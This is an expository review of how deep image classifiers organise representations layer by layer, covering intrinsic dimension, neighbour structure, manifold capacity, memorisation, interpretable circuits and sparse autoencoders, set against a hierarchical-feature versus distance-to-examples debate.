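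Classes with few examples can collapse harmfully. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, studied networks that learn classes in sequence and retrain on a small stored sample of the old ones. When the old classes make up less than a critical share of the training data, their representations shrink towards a single region near zero, and their weight vectors become identical. Sampling old and new classes equally often during training prevents this.

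Even then, the mean of a few stored images can differ from the mean of all images of that class. The network collapses the stored images onto their own mean and places its boundaries based on that mean, so it mislabels many other images of the old classes. A linear probe trained on more of the old images classifies them much better, so the representation contains information about these classes that the network's learned comparison with averages doesn't use.

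### Collapse in earlier layers

If earlier layers collapsed as completely as the last one, the whole network could work as a series of comparisons with class means. Hui and colleagues tested a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, the middle layer collapsed later and less strongly, and the first layer collapsed least. They call this result preliminary.

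Later work supports the same conclusion. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites findings of weaker collapse in intermediate layers. It also examines which units are active together in each layer for each class. These patterns became more variable within a class during the terminal phase, even as the last-layer representations converged. *Flat oceans* (2026) found that how strongly features cluster depends on the layer and on the units' non-linear function, and that networks without one did not cluster their features to a comparable degree.

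One can also apply the nearest-class-mean rule to an intermediate layer and count how often its prediction matches the whole network's, a measure defined in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). A high match rate at some depth would mean that the network has largely determined the label by that layer. It would not explain how the layers up to that point brought the images of a class together, which depends on how they reshape the set of points each class occupies.

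## Dimension and class separation measured layer by layer

In each layer, the points that represent all images of one class form a class manifold. The manifold for "cat" includes a point for every pose, size and lighting in which someone could photograph a cat. Researchers have measured how many dimensions these manifolds have, which images are neighbours, how easily flat boundaries separate the classes, and how much a slight deformation of an image changes the network's output. Several of these measures depend on the distances between examples, so a layer that does well on them will usually also work well with a nearest-neighbour rule. A measure can therefore help decide between the training-distance and hierarchical-feature accounts only where they predict different values for it.

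### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimates dimension from each image's distances to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second-nearest, *r*₂. If points fill *d* dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance *r* of an image grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, and the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂ around the image. The probability that *r*₂ is more than μ times *r*₁ is therefore the share of that ball's volume within *r*₂/μ of its centre, which is μ^(−*d*). The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of all points in two dimensions, but for only about one point in a million in twenty dimensions.

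It follows that the average of log(*r*₂/*r*₁) is 1/*d*, so the estimate is

*d* ≈ 1 / (mean of log(*r*₂/*r*₁)).

A mean of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and a mean of 0.05 gives about 20. At a dimension of 20, the second neighbour is typically only 5% farther away than the first. Because the method uses only short distances, it also works on curved surfaces. A line wound into a spiral needs two coordinates to plot, but its estimated dimension is 1 if the points along it are dense enough.

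### Dimension rises in early layers and falls in later ones

Ansuini and colleagues applied this estimate to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven large categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension of a category rose to between 100 and 120 about a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network, then fell. Measured on images from all ImageNet classes, the dimension in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower final dimension made fewer test errors (correlation 0.94). The newer designs were also more accurate for other reasons, so the correlation does not show that lowering the dimension improves accuracy.

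A year earlier, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, had found a similarly low intrinsic dimension with a different method. They linked neighbouring images into a graph, measured distances along its edges, and compared the spread of those distances with the spread on spheres of known dimension. They estimated that the 512-number representation of a ResNet-34 had an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained a second network to compress the 512 numbers into 19 while preserving the distances. Accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers retained most of the class information. The drop could mean that the estimate is too low or that the compression was imperfect.

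These few dimensions describe a curved surface rather than a flat subspace. Ansuini and colleagues estimated a dimension of 18 for VGG-16's last hidden layer, but capturing 90% of the variance there took about 200 straight directions. The number of straight directions changed from layer to layer in much the same way before and after training. The two-neighbour estimate was nearly constant across the layers of the untrained network, and rose and then fell only in the trained one.

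Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same rise and fall in two smaller networks, trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured each class's dimension at very short distances and at the typical distance between its images. The ReLU step multiplied the dimension by about 1.16 on average, while the weighted sums before it did most of the compression. Short-distance dimension rose almost steadily across the layers of their untrained ResNet, unlike the flat profile of the untrained VGG-16. Training raised that dimension slightly in the early layers and lowered it a lot in the final ones, so the fall is better evidence of learning than the rise.

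Recanatesi and colleagues also proposed that the fall is caused by training on random batches, which makes the weights jitter. They modelled this jitter as random noise in the output weights. On average, the noise adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared activations in the hidden layer. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with activations 1 and 3, and the output uses only the first. Setting the second activation to zero leaves the output unchanged but lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 1. Gradient descent therefore tends to remove directions the output does not need. They proved that it removes all such directions in a two-layer linear network.

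This mechanism fits the hierarchy account, but it also helps a nearest-neighbour rule, because images no longer differ in irrelevant directions. If points are evenly spread, halving the distance to the nearest example takes about 4,000 times as much data in 12 dimensions and about 10^30 times as much in 100. If the peak estimates are roughly right, comparing images with stored examples would be much harder in the early layers than in the last one.

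When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels until it fitted them all, the dimension instead grew in the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum of ten in the output layer. A low final dimension therefore seems to depend on labels that match visible patterns, although a network can still agree with a neighbour vote after training on random labels.

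### Why the estimates can mislead

Finite samples make estimates of high dimensions unreliable. At high dimensions, the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so small errors in the ratio of their distances can change the estimate substantially. Raising the mean log ratio from 0.010 to 0.012, for example, lowers the estimated dimension from 100 to 83. Real samples are also too sparse for the assumption of even spacing to hold. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, including all the peaks in their curves.

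Stretching data along one direction can also lower its estimated dimension. If points are spread evenly over a square and we multiply one coordinate by a million, the square becomes a strip so long that the neighbours of any point lie almost exactly along it, and the estimate drops from 2 to 1. A layer that shrinks the long coordinate back raises the estimate to 2 again without adding any information. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that a real network could remove such a stretch in its early layers. On their synthetic data, which has no stretched direction, the measured dimension fell steadily with depth.

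Ansuini and colleagues deliberately produced an early rise in dimension. They brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, uniform across its pixels, which stretched the data along a single direction in pixel space and lowered the estimated dimension of the input from 13 to 3. A small network trained on the original digits showed no early rise in dimension, but the same network trained on the brightened digits did, and it still reached about 98% accuracy. The early layers apparently reduced the influence of brightness, which does not affect the label, so the estimator could detect the variation in shape. An early rise in dimension can therefore accompany a simpler task, and does not contradict the idea that each layer discards irrelevant detail.

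Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rise cannot be an increase in true dimension. They define the dimension around a point as the *d* for which the share of the data within a radius *r* shrinks like *r*^*d* as *r* goes to zero. Suppose a layer can lengthen any distance by at most a factor *L*. All the data within *r* of a point then ends up within *L* × *r* of the point's new position. The share of data near the new position therefore shrinks no faster than before, so the dimension cannot rise. Almost all standard layers have such a limit. Self-attention, which transformers use to mix information between patches, has one as long as its inputs are bounded.

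The published curves do rise, even when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension within single ImageNet classes, so the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. They found that in the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances 1 and 1.5 both move 3 units farther away, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.5 to 1.125, and the estimate from this one pair rises from about 2.5 to 8.5. In language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, the estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a description of that spread.

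However, a rule that compares images with stored examples depends on the actual distances between those examples, not on the limit as distances approach zero. The estimates can therefore still indicate where such a rule would perform poorly, even though they are wrong as measurements of dimension.

### How neighbours change from layer to layer

Neighbour overlap measures how much two layers place the same images close together. For each image, it is the share of the *k* nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among the *k* nearest in the other. If an image's five nearest neighbours are A, B, C, D and E in one layer and B, E, F, G and H in the other, the overlap is 2/5. The overlap between the layers is the average over all images. A variant compares neighbours in a single layer with class labels, measuring the average share of an image's neighbours that share its class.

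Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, applied this measure to ResNet-152 with 90,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and *k* = 30. The overlap with the output layer stayed close to zero until layer 142, then rose to 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152, the last before the output. The share of neighbours from the correct class rose from 0.10 at layer 142 to 0.72 at layer 152. A share of 0.10 is about thirty times what chance would give with 300 classes, so the neighbours at layer 142 carry some class information.

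Doimo and colleagues also looked, without using labels, for density peaks, which are regions where images lie close together. They estimated the density around each image from the distances to its neighbours. An image is at a peak if it has a higher density than all its neighbours and does not belong to the neighbourhood of a denser image. Every other image joins the peak of its nearest denser neighbour. Two peaks merge if the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable.

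| Layer of ResNet-152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | two large ones, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | one |
| 97 | two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artefacts (man-made objects) |
| 142 | the same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | groups such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles start to separate |
| 148 | many more peaks, for single classes or groups of similar ones |
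| 152 | about one per class |

The two large peaks match the categories of animals and artefacts only loosely. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), the score at layer 142 was 0.22, which for two groups of equal size corresponds to about 73% of the images in the right peak. In the output layer, the peaks for related classes remain connected by regions of higher density. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks in order of these connections, they got a tree that resembled a biological classification, with mammals on one side and similar dog breeds on neighbouring branches.

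The results are evidence against a nearest-neighbour search in the middle layers. At layer 34, the peaks have merged and a few images appear in most neighbour lists. The most frequent is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. These frequent neighbours are mostly simple pictures of things like dots or blobs on a plain background. A vote in that layer would rely on the same few images for most inputs, whatever those inputs showed. If ResNet-152 does compare inputs with stored examples, it must do so in roughly the last ten of its 150 or so layers.

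However, the coarse-to-fine order is only indirect evidence for the hierarchy account, which concerns the parts of objects. The density peaks show a hierarchy of categories, such as the breeds within "dog". A network could separate animals from artefacts because animals share parts, or because they share textures or backgrounds.

The change looks more or less abrupt depending on the measure and the data. In the same network, similarity to the output rose steadily from the early layers when measured with linear CKA, a score that compares the overall arrangement of points in two layers. The late jump returned when Doimo and colleagues used a version that counts only very close pairs. Linear probes on a ResNet-50 also improved gradually over many blocks. The middle layers thus make classes easier to separate with flat boundaries before images of the same class become close neighbours. On CIFAR-10,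 the neighbour lists became ordered much more smoothly, and on MNIST 78% of neighbours in pixel space already had the correct class. The estimated dimension also stayed almost constant across the layers on MNIST, so a change in neighbours need not come with a change in dimension.

The main result for vision transformers comes from Doimo's 2022 thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025). A vision transformer trained on ImageNet also separated broad groups before individual classes, but more gradually, and the peaks already appeared in the middle of the network. The layer at which neighbours become useful therefore depends on the architecture. In iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images without labels, the peaks did not match ImageNet's classes, but images of the same class were close neighbours in the middle layers, where the estimated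 dimension reached a minimum. Classes can therefore form neighbourhoods without labels, although generating images does not require the model's output to preserve them.

### Manifold capacity

Capacity measures class separation with flat boundaries instead of neighbours. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, builds it up from a theorem about single points that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Give each of *P* points in *N* dimensions a random label, plus or minus. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two labels for a fraction

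2 × [C(*P* − 1, 0) + C(*P* − 1, 1) + … + C(*P* − 1, *N* − 1)] / 2^*P*

of the possible labellings, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For four points in two dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 3)/16, or one half. The fraction is one half whenever *P* = 2*N* and drops quickly beyond that in high dimensions, so the capacity for points is two per dimension.

For images, each point becomes a class manifold, and all images of a class must get the same label. Manifold capacity is the number of classes per unit at which about half of the random labellings are separable. It can be measured by projecting the representations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions until only about half of the labellings are separable. If 100 classes reach that point at 400 dimensions, the capacity is 0.25. The minimum capacity depends on the number of images per class. With 50 images per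 class and no structure, the boundary must treat the images as unrelated points, so the capacity is 2/50 = 0.04.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give an approximate formula for how the shape of the clouds determines capacity,

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*,

where the radius *R* is the size of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and *D* is the number of directions in which the cloud varies. Both depend only on the points that constrain the boundary, so *D* is not the intrinsic dimension from the two-neighbour method. A radius of 1 and a dimension of 20 give a capacity of 0.10. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.20, and halving the radius raises it to 0.25. For a cloud twice as large, with a capacity of 0.0625, halving the dimension helps more than halving the radius (0.125 against 0.10).

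Correlation between the classes also affects how easily they can be separated. If the centres for "cat" and "dog" lie in nearly the same direction, a boundary that separates them leaves little room for error. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) refined the theory to include such correlations.

Small, well-separated clouds have high capacity and also suit a nearest-neighbour vote, so high capacity often doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. When clouds are long and thin, the nearest-neighbour rule and a linear boundary can disagree. Suppose class A has examples at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and class B has examples at (5, 1), (15, 1) and (25, 1). A new class A image at (6, 0) is closest to a B example, so the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels it, but a horizontal boundary at height 0.5 classifies it correctly.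 Comparing capacity with nearest-neighbour accuracy on the same layer would therefore be more informative than either measure alone.

Chung found that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, increases the capacity of the class manifolds. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured the manifolds' capacity, radius and dimension across the layers of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. At the point in training with the best test accuracy, capacity rose in the deeper layers as radius and dimension shrank.

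### Where networks memorise

Stephenson and colleagues used capacity to find the layers in which a network memorises individual images. They gave random labels to a fraction of the training images and trained without weight decay, in most cases until the network fitted more than 99% of the training set. They then compared four groups of images:

- correctly labelled training images
- relabelled training images, grouped by their random labels
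- the same relabelled images, grouped by their true classes
- test images

Before memorisation set in, the relabelled images grouped by true class had the same geometry as the test images. The network classified many of them correctly, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels. Their capacity when grouped by random label stayed near the minimum of 0.04. By the end of training, the pattern had reversed in the last layers, as capacity rose for the random labels and fell for the true classes. The early layers hardly changed and still grouped relabelled images by true class. Baldock and colleagues found a similar switch in neighbour votes on CIFAR-10.

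Stephenson and colleagues also tested this by taking the fully trained VGG-16 and resetting the weights of one layer at a time to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer undid most of the memorisation, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. The resulting network's accuracy on test images was more than 90% of the best reached earlier in training. Resetting an early layer did not have this effect.

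Gradients in the early layers did not become small until well after memorisation, so small gradients do not explain why those layers memorise less. Stephenson and colleagues attribute the delay in memorisation to contributions that cancel near the start of training. An image labelled "cat" changes the weight between a unit and the cat score in proportion to how far the unit's activation on that image differs from its average. If ten real cats each activate the unit by 1 more than average, their contributions add up to 10. Ten random images labelled "cat" activate it above average about as often as below, so their contributions mostly cancel. Training therefore begins with features that many images of a class share.

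This is stronger evidence for the hierarchy account than the geometry alone, because the early layers remained useful after the network had memorised every training label. If a network mainly stored individual examples throughout its layers, replacing one late layer should not restore most of its accuracy on new images. The last layers could still compare inputs with training examples, and the neighbours in ResNet-152 also become ordered in those layers.

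Class geometry also changes with network size in double descent, a pattern in which larger networks first do worse on test images and then better. When Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of increasing width with 10% random labels, the dimension of the test classes at the end of training fell, rose and fell again, while their radius changed in only one direction. A higher dimension makes classes harder to separate with a flat boundary, which would explain the worse accuracy at intermediate widths, but the experiment does not show what raises the dimension.

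### Different kinds of feature learning

Chou and colleagues used capacity to compare networks ranging from lazy training, in which the features stay almost fixed, to strong feature learning. A single scale factor controls how fast the hidden layers learn relative to the output weights. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy improved during both lazy and feature-learning runs, but the last layer's capacity on test images rose more when the features changed more. For a two-layer network trained on artificial data for one step of gradient descent, they proved that a larger step gives higher capacity and that accuracy rises with capacity.

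Networks can reach high capacity in different ways. In two-layer networks trained on artificial clouds of points, moderate feature learning shrank both the radius and the dimension of each class. With stronger feature learning, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling. The classes then resemble the long, thin clouds that suit a flat boundary better than a neighbour vote. The term "feature learning" covers both cases, although the difference between them matters for the distance account.

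The geometry also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, and accuracy curves alone would not show most of the stages it went through. In VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the classes first became compact, then more aligned with one another, then less aligned as they moved apart, and finally their centres became even less correlated.

More feature learning can make a network's features less useful for new tasks. Chou and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy improved as the scale factor rose to about 0.1, then dropped sharply at around 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a corrupted version of its images did not drop in the same way. The drop in probe accuracy coincided with a larger radius of the new classes in VGG-11 and a higher dimension in ResNet-18. Hui and colleagues found a similar problem when they retrained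 collapsed networks on finer classes. Features fitted closely to ten classes can therefore work poorly for comparing images of other things, whether by distance or with a linear classifier.

### Sensitivity to smooth deformations

Researchers can also deform an image and record how much the network's output changes. A smooth deformation shifts neighbouring pixels slightly and together, as if the image were printed on rubber and stretched. This rarely changes the label, so one long-standing explanation of deep networks is that they learn to ignore such deformations.

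Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) corrected this explanation in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone. The researchers generated random deformations of a chosen size and found that a network's stability to them did not correlate strongly with its accuracy. A network can be stable simply because its output changes little under any alteration, including ones that should change the label.

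They therefore divided the output's sensitivity to smooth deformations by its sensitivity to generic alterations of the image. This ratio, *R*, is about 1 before training, and training lowered it by several orders of magnitude in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was close to 0.2 × √*R*, so a fourfold reduction in *R* corresponds to half the error. An *R* of 0.01, for example, corresponds to an error of 2%.

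Unlike most of the layer measurements, this one directly tests whether networks rely on pixel distance. A classifier equally sensitive to all directions in pixel space would respond about equally to a smooth deformation and to random noise of the same size, giving a ratio near 1. Trained networks respond far less to the deformation, so their outputs do not depend on plain pixel distance. The ratio cannot show whether a network uses learned features or distance to training examples in a learned space, because a nearest-neighbour vote in a layer insensitive to deformations would also be insensitive to them.

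It is also unclear whether stability to deformations causes better accuracy or only accompanies it. In Tomasini and Wyart's synthetic data, stability and better accuracy appeared at the same training set size, which suggests a common cause.

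## What individual features respond to and how they combine

Measurements of whole layers show that classes become easier to separate with depth, but they don't show which image properties the layers compute. Researchers therefore examine single units and directions that combine several units. The hierarchy account makes three claims about these features, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
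|---|---|
| Features become more complex with depth | Deep units respond to the same simple patterns as early ones |
| Later features are composed of recognisable earlier ones | A "car" unit draws on a jumble of unrelated units, not on wheels and windows |
| The label depends on the arrangement of the parts | The label stays the same when the parts trade places |

Suppose one layer has a window unit and a wheel unit, each of which outputs 1 wherever its part appears and 0 elsewhere. A unit in the next layer adds the window output from the upper half of the image to the wheel output from the lower half, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero. It outputs 0.5 if the window is in the upper half and the wheel is in the lower half, and 0 if their positions are swapped. If it counted windows and wheels anywhere in the image, it would output 0.5 in both cases. Both versions combine parts,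 but only the first depends on how the parts are arranged.

### Finding what a unit responds to

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to collect the images that activate it most. But those images may share several properties, so they may not show which one the unit responds to. For example, many of the photographs that most activate one unit in InceptionV1, the 2014 network also called GoogLeNet, show clocks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) found that the unit responds to curves, which clocks contain.

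In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) ran a network's operations in reverse to show which pattern in an image activated a given unit. They kept that unit's activation, set the rest of its layer to zero and projected the result back to pixels. They did this for the nine images that most strongly activated each unit they examined, in a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects in varying poses. The pictures also showed poorly formed patterns in the first layer of an earlier design. Using smaller, more closely spaced patterns lowered the top-five error rate (the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's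 top five guesses) from 18.1% to 16.5%.

Feature visualisation creates a new image instead of searching for an existing one. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels *x* in the direction that raises the unit's activation *a*, using the update *x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*, where η is the step size. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, not because it merely tends to appear alongside what the unit detects. But the method finds only the most extreme stimulus. Most of a unit's activations are weak, and these could be responses to something quite different.

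With both methods, a person still has to name what the pictures have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step using 63,305 images in which people had outlined examples of 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations. They then scored the unit on each concept by dividing the area where the marked and outlined regions overlapped by the total area the two covered. They counted the unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

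That threshold is lenient. If a unit's strongest regions cover 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 3,000, an overlap of about 154 pixels is enough, since 154/(1,000 + 3,000 − 154) = 0.04. The unit would count as a lamp detector even though about 85% of the area of its strongest regions fell outside lamps. The method also cannot find a concept that nobody has outlined.

Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers of the networks that Bau and colleagues tested, and object and part detectors became common in the last convolutional layer. Together with the earlier pictures, this is strong evidence that features become more complex with depth. The architecture partly explains this increase, because only deeper units take input from an area of the image large enough to contain a whole object.

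When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's representation, making each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones, most of the matches between units and concepts disappeared. A rotation leaves the distance between any two images unchanged, so a nearest-neighbour vote would give the same labels before and after. The match between units and concepts is therefore a property of the network that distances between images cannot reveal.

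### Tracing a circuit from edges to curves

If we know what two units respond to, we can interpret the weight between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this in *Zoom In* to study circuits, small groups of features and the weights that connect them. Their most thorough example is a family of ten curve units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation.

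Cammarata and colleagues first checked that the units respond to curves. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. As they rotated an image, one unit's response faded and the next unit's grew. Drawings of curves raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. Clear curves produced the strongest activations, and curves facing another way produced the most negative values before the non-linear step.

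The evidence that these units respond only to curves is weaker. The unit Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly. When they weighted each case by its activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the person sorting the images had missed. The units are also fragile, since a barely visible change to a drawn curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

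The circuit starts with units that each respond to edges at one angle. These feed units for lines and small, crude curves, which feed the ten curve units. Each connection between a crude curve unit and a curve unit is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one per position. When the two units have similar orientations, the positive weights trace out the curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces that point the right way at each position. Crude curves with the opposite orientation get negative weights.

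The next layer uses the curve units to build complex shapes and three-dimensional forms. One unit in this layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The images that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better described as a detector for a tilted circle. Features at this depth begin to correspond to parts of objects. The team's survey of the first five layers, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, also lists detectors for eyes and crude ones for very small heads.

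To check their reading of the weights, the researchers rebuilt the circuit without copying it. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers by following the steps above. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built curve units respond much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. They were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the written rules leave out some of what the network learned.

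In a trivial sense, every feature in a network is composed of earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the layer before. For one family of simple shapes, the rebuilt circuit supports the stronger claim that a person can name the intermediate features and that these are enough to produce the later one.

### Dog heads, cars and units with several meanings

ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for them. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, then join in units that respond to a head facing either way. Within each pathway, the units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, so the circuit depends on how the parts are arranged. But other connections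 bypass the two pathways and let fur or a snout influence the later head units directly.

Olah also tested part of this circuit by removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, which shows that the unit influences the output and isn't just active when such animals appear.

The car circuit resembles the toy example. One unit combines window features in the upper part of its field with wheel features in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

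Superposition limits what researchers can learn by tracing weights. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The evidence that later features are composed of nameable parts is therefore good in early layers but limited to selected examples in deeper ones.

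Researchers disagree about how common understandable units are. Olah and colleagues considered most units understandable, or at least most of the directions they examined. *ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts in vision models, treats understandable units as lucky exceptions.

### Splitting a layer into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, or dictionary. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical example. The activation **x** of an image patch has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder turns it into 8,192 feature strengths **z**, then back into an approximation of **x**:

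**z** = ReLU(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁) and **x̂** = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂.

Training minimises the difference between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty of λ times the average size of the feature strengths, with λ = 0.01. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three things, each as a direction of length 1: dogs as (1, 0), cats as (0, 1) and cars as (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to dogs and cars, and the second to cats and cars. An activation of (0.71, 0.71) could mean a car with strength 1, or a dog and a cat with strength 0.71 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the penalty on total strength favours the car. That is correct if the image shows a car, but a photograph of a dog beside a cat could produce the same activation and also be read as a car.

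The method finds features that studying units one at a time misses, such as additional curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. But the user chooses the length of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and two training runs on the same network can give different features. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the later layers use the dictionary's features.

### Concepts in a self-supervised transformer

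Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this method to train a dictionary of 32,000 concepts on the last layer of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. Each image patch could use only eight concepts, yet the reconstruction captured over 88% of the variance. To make the dictionary stable from run to run, they required every concept to be a weighted average of real activations.

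They then fitted linear classifiers for several tasks and measured each concept's contribution, which is its average strength multiplied by how well its direction matches the classifier's weights. The top 50 concepts for dividing an image into regions all marked the borders of objects. The important concepts for estimating depth fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail respectively. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trained one shared dictionary on several models, also found concepts for converging lines and depth that were active only in DINOv2.

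Classification used a wider range of concepts, and not all of them were objects or parts. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important concepts included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They disappear when the researchers mask the animal, so they are not background detectors. A hierarchy of parts does not predict such features. They also show a weakness of heat maps, which here would suggest that the classifier relies on the grass around the rabbit.

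The dictionary also violated sparse autoencoders' assumption that concepts are nearly independent directions. Concepts that served the same task pointed in similar directions, and some pairs with opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions.

Fel and colleagues propose that each concept is a point in the representation space, called an archetype, and that an image patch has the concept to the degree that it lies close to that point. A patch might combine a mixture of animal archetypes that is mostly "rabbit" with a mixture of colour archetypes that is mostly "brown", and its representation would be the sum of the two. Attention produces sums of this form because each attention head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds these outputs together. Under this proposal, moving past the rabbit archetype makes a patch less rabbit-like, whereas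 if concepts were directions, moving further along "rabbit" would always make it more so.

This would bring a form of distance into the features themselves, although the archetypes are not labelled training images. Fel and colleagues emphasise that the evidence is preliminary. Mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstructed its patches at least as well as the sparse dictionary did, but a single dictionary had to work for every image, which is harder. Straight lines between two patches soon left the region that real patches occupy, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed inside it, but the same would be true of many other curved shapes. DINOv2's training method also scores images against 128,000 learned prototypes, which may make this geometry more likely in DINOv2 than in other models.

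### Random shapes in place of learned ones

Finding recognisable parts in a network does not show that it needs them. Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon (2013), in *On the Role of Shape Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision*, tested this in an older kind of hierarchical network. The network detects edges at four angles, keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and compares the result with a set of stored shapes, or prototypes. The match score between a patch **x** and a prototype **p** is exp(−5‖**x** − **p**‖²), which is highest when the two are identical. A linear classifier then chooses the label using each prototype's highest match score anywhere in the image.

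The usual prototypes in such networks are patches copied from training images, so the middle layer measures distance to pieces of training examples. Thomure and colleagues replaced all 4,075 of them with random numbers. The network's performance at telling cars from planes and one face from another was almost unchanged at all seven levels of variation in position, size and viewing angle. Performance was also similar with only ten prototypes of either kind. The best copied prototypes for the face task responded to particular parts of faces, while the best random ones had no visible preference for any shape.

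The earlier test used computer-generated objects pasted onto photographs. *The Performance of Random Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision* (Stewart, 2015) repeated it on 11,540 natural photographs with 20 kinds of object, using simple edge counts as a baseline. Copied prototypes beat the baseline throughout. Random prototypes beat it for three kinds of object, matched it for ten and did worse for seven. Real shapes therefore did help on natural images.

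Neither study trained its prototypes to predict labels, so the results are little evidence of how much learned features help in networks trained by gradient descent. They do show that edge detection, pooling and a trained final classifier can give good accuracy even when people cannot interpret the features in between, which makes accuracy alone weak evidence that a network has learned to detect parts of objects.

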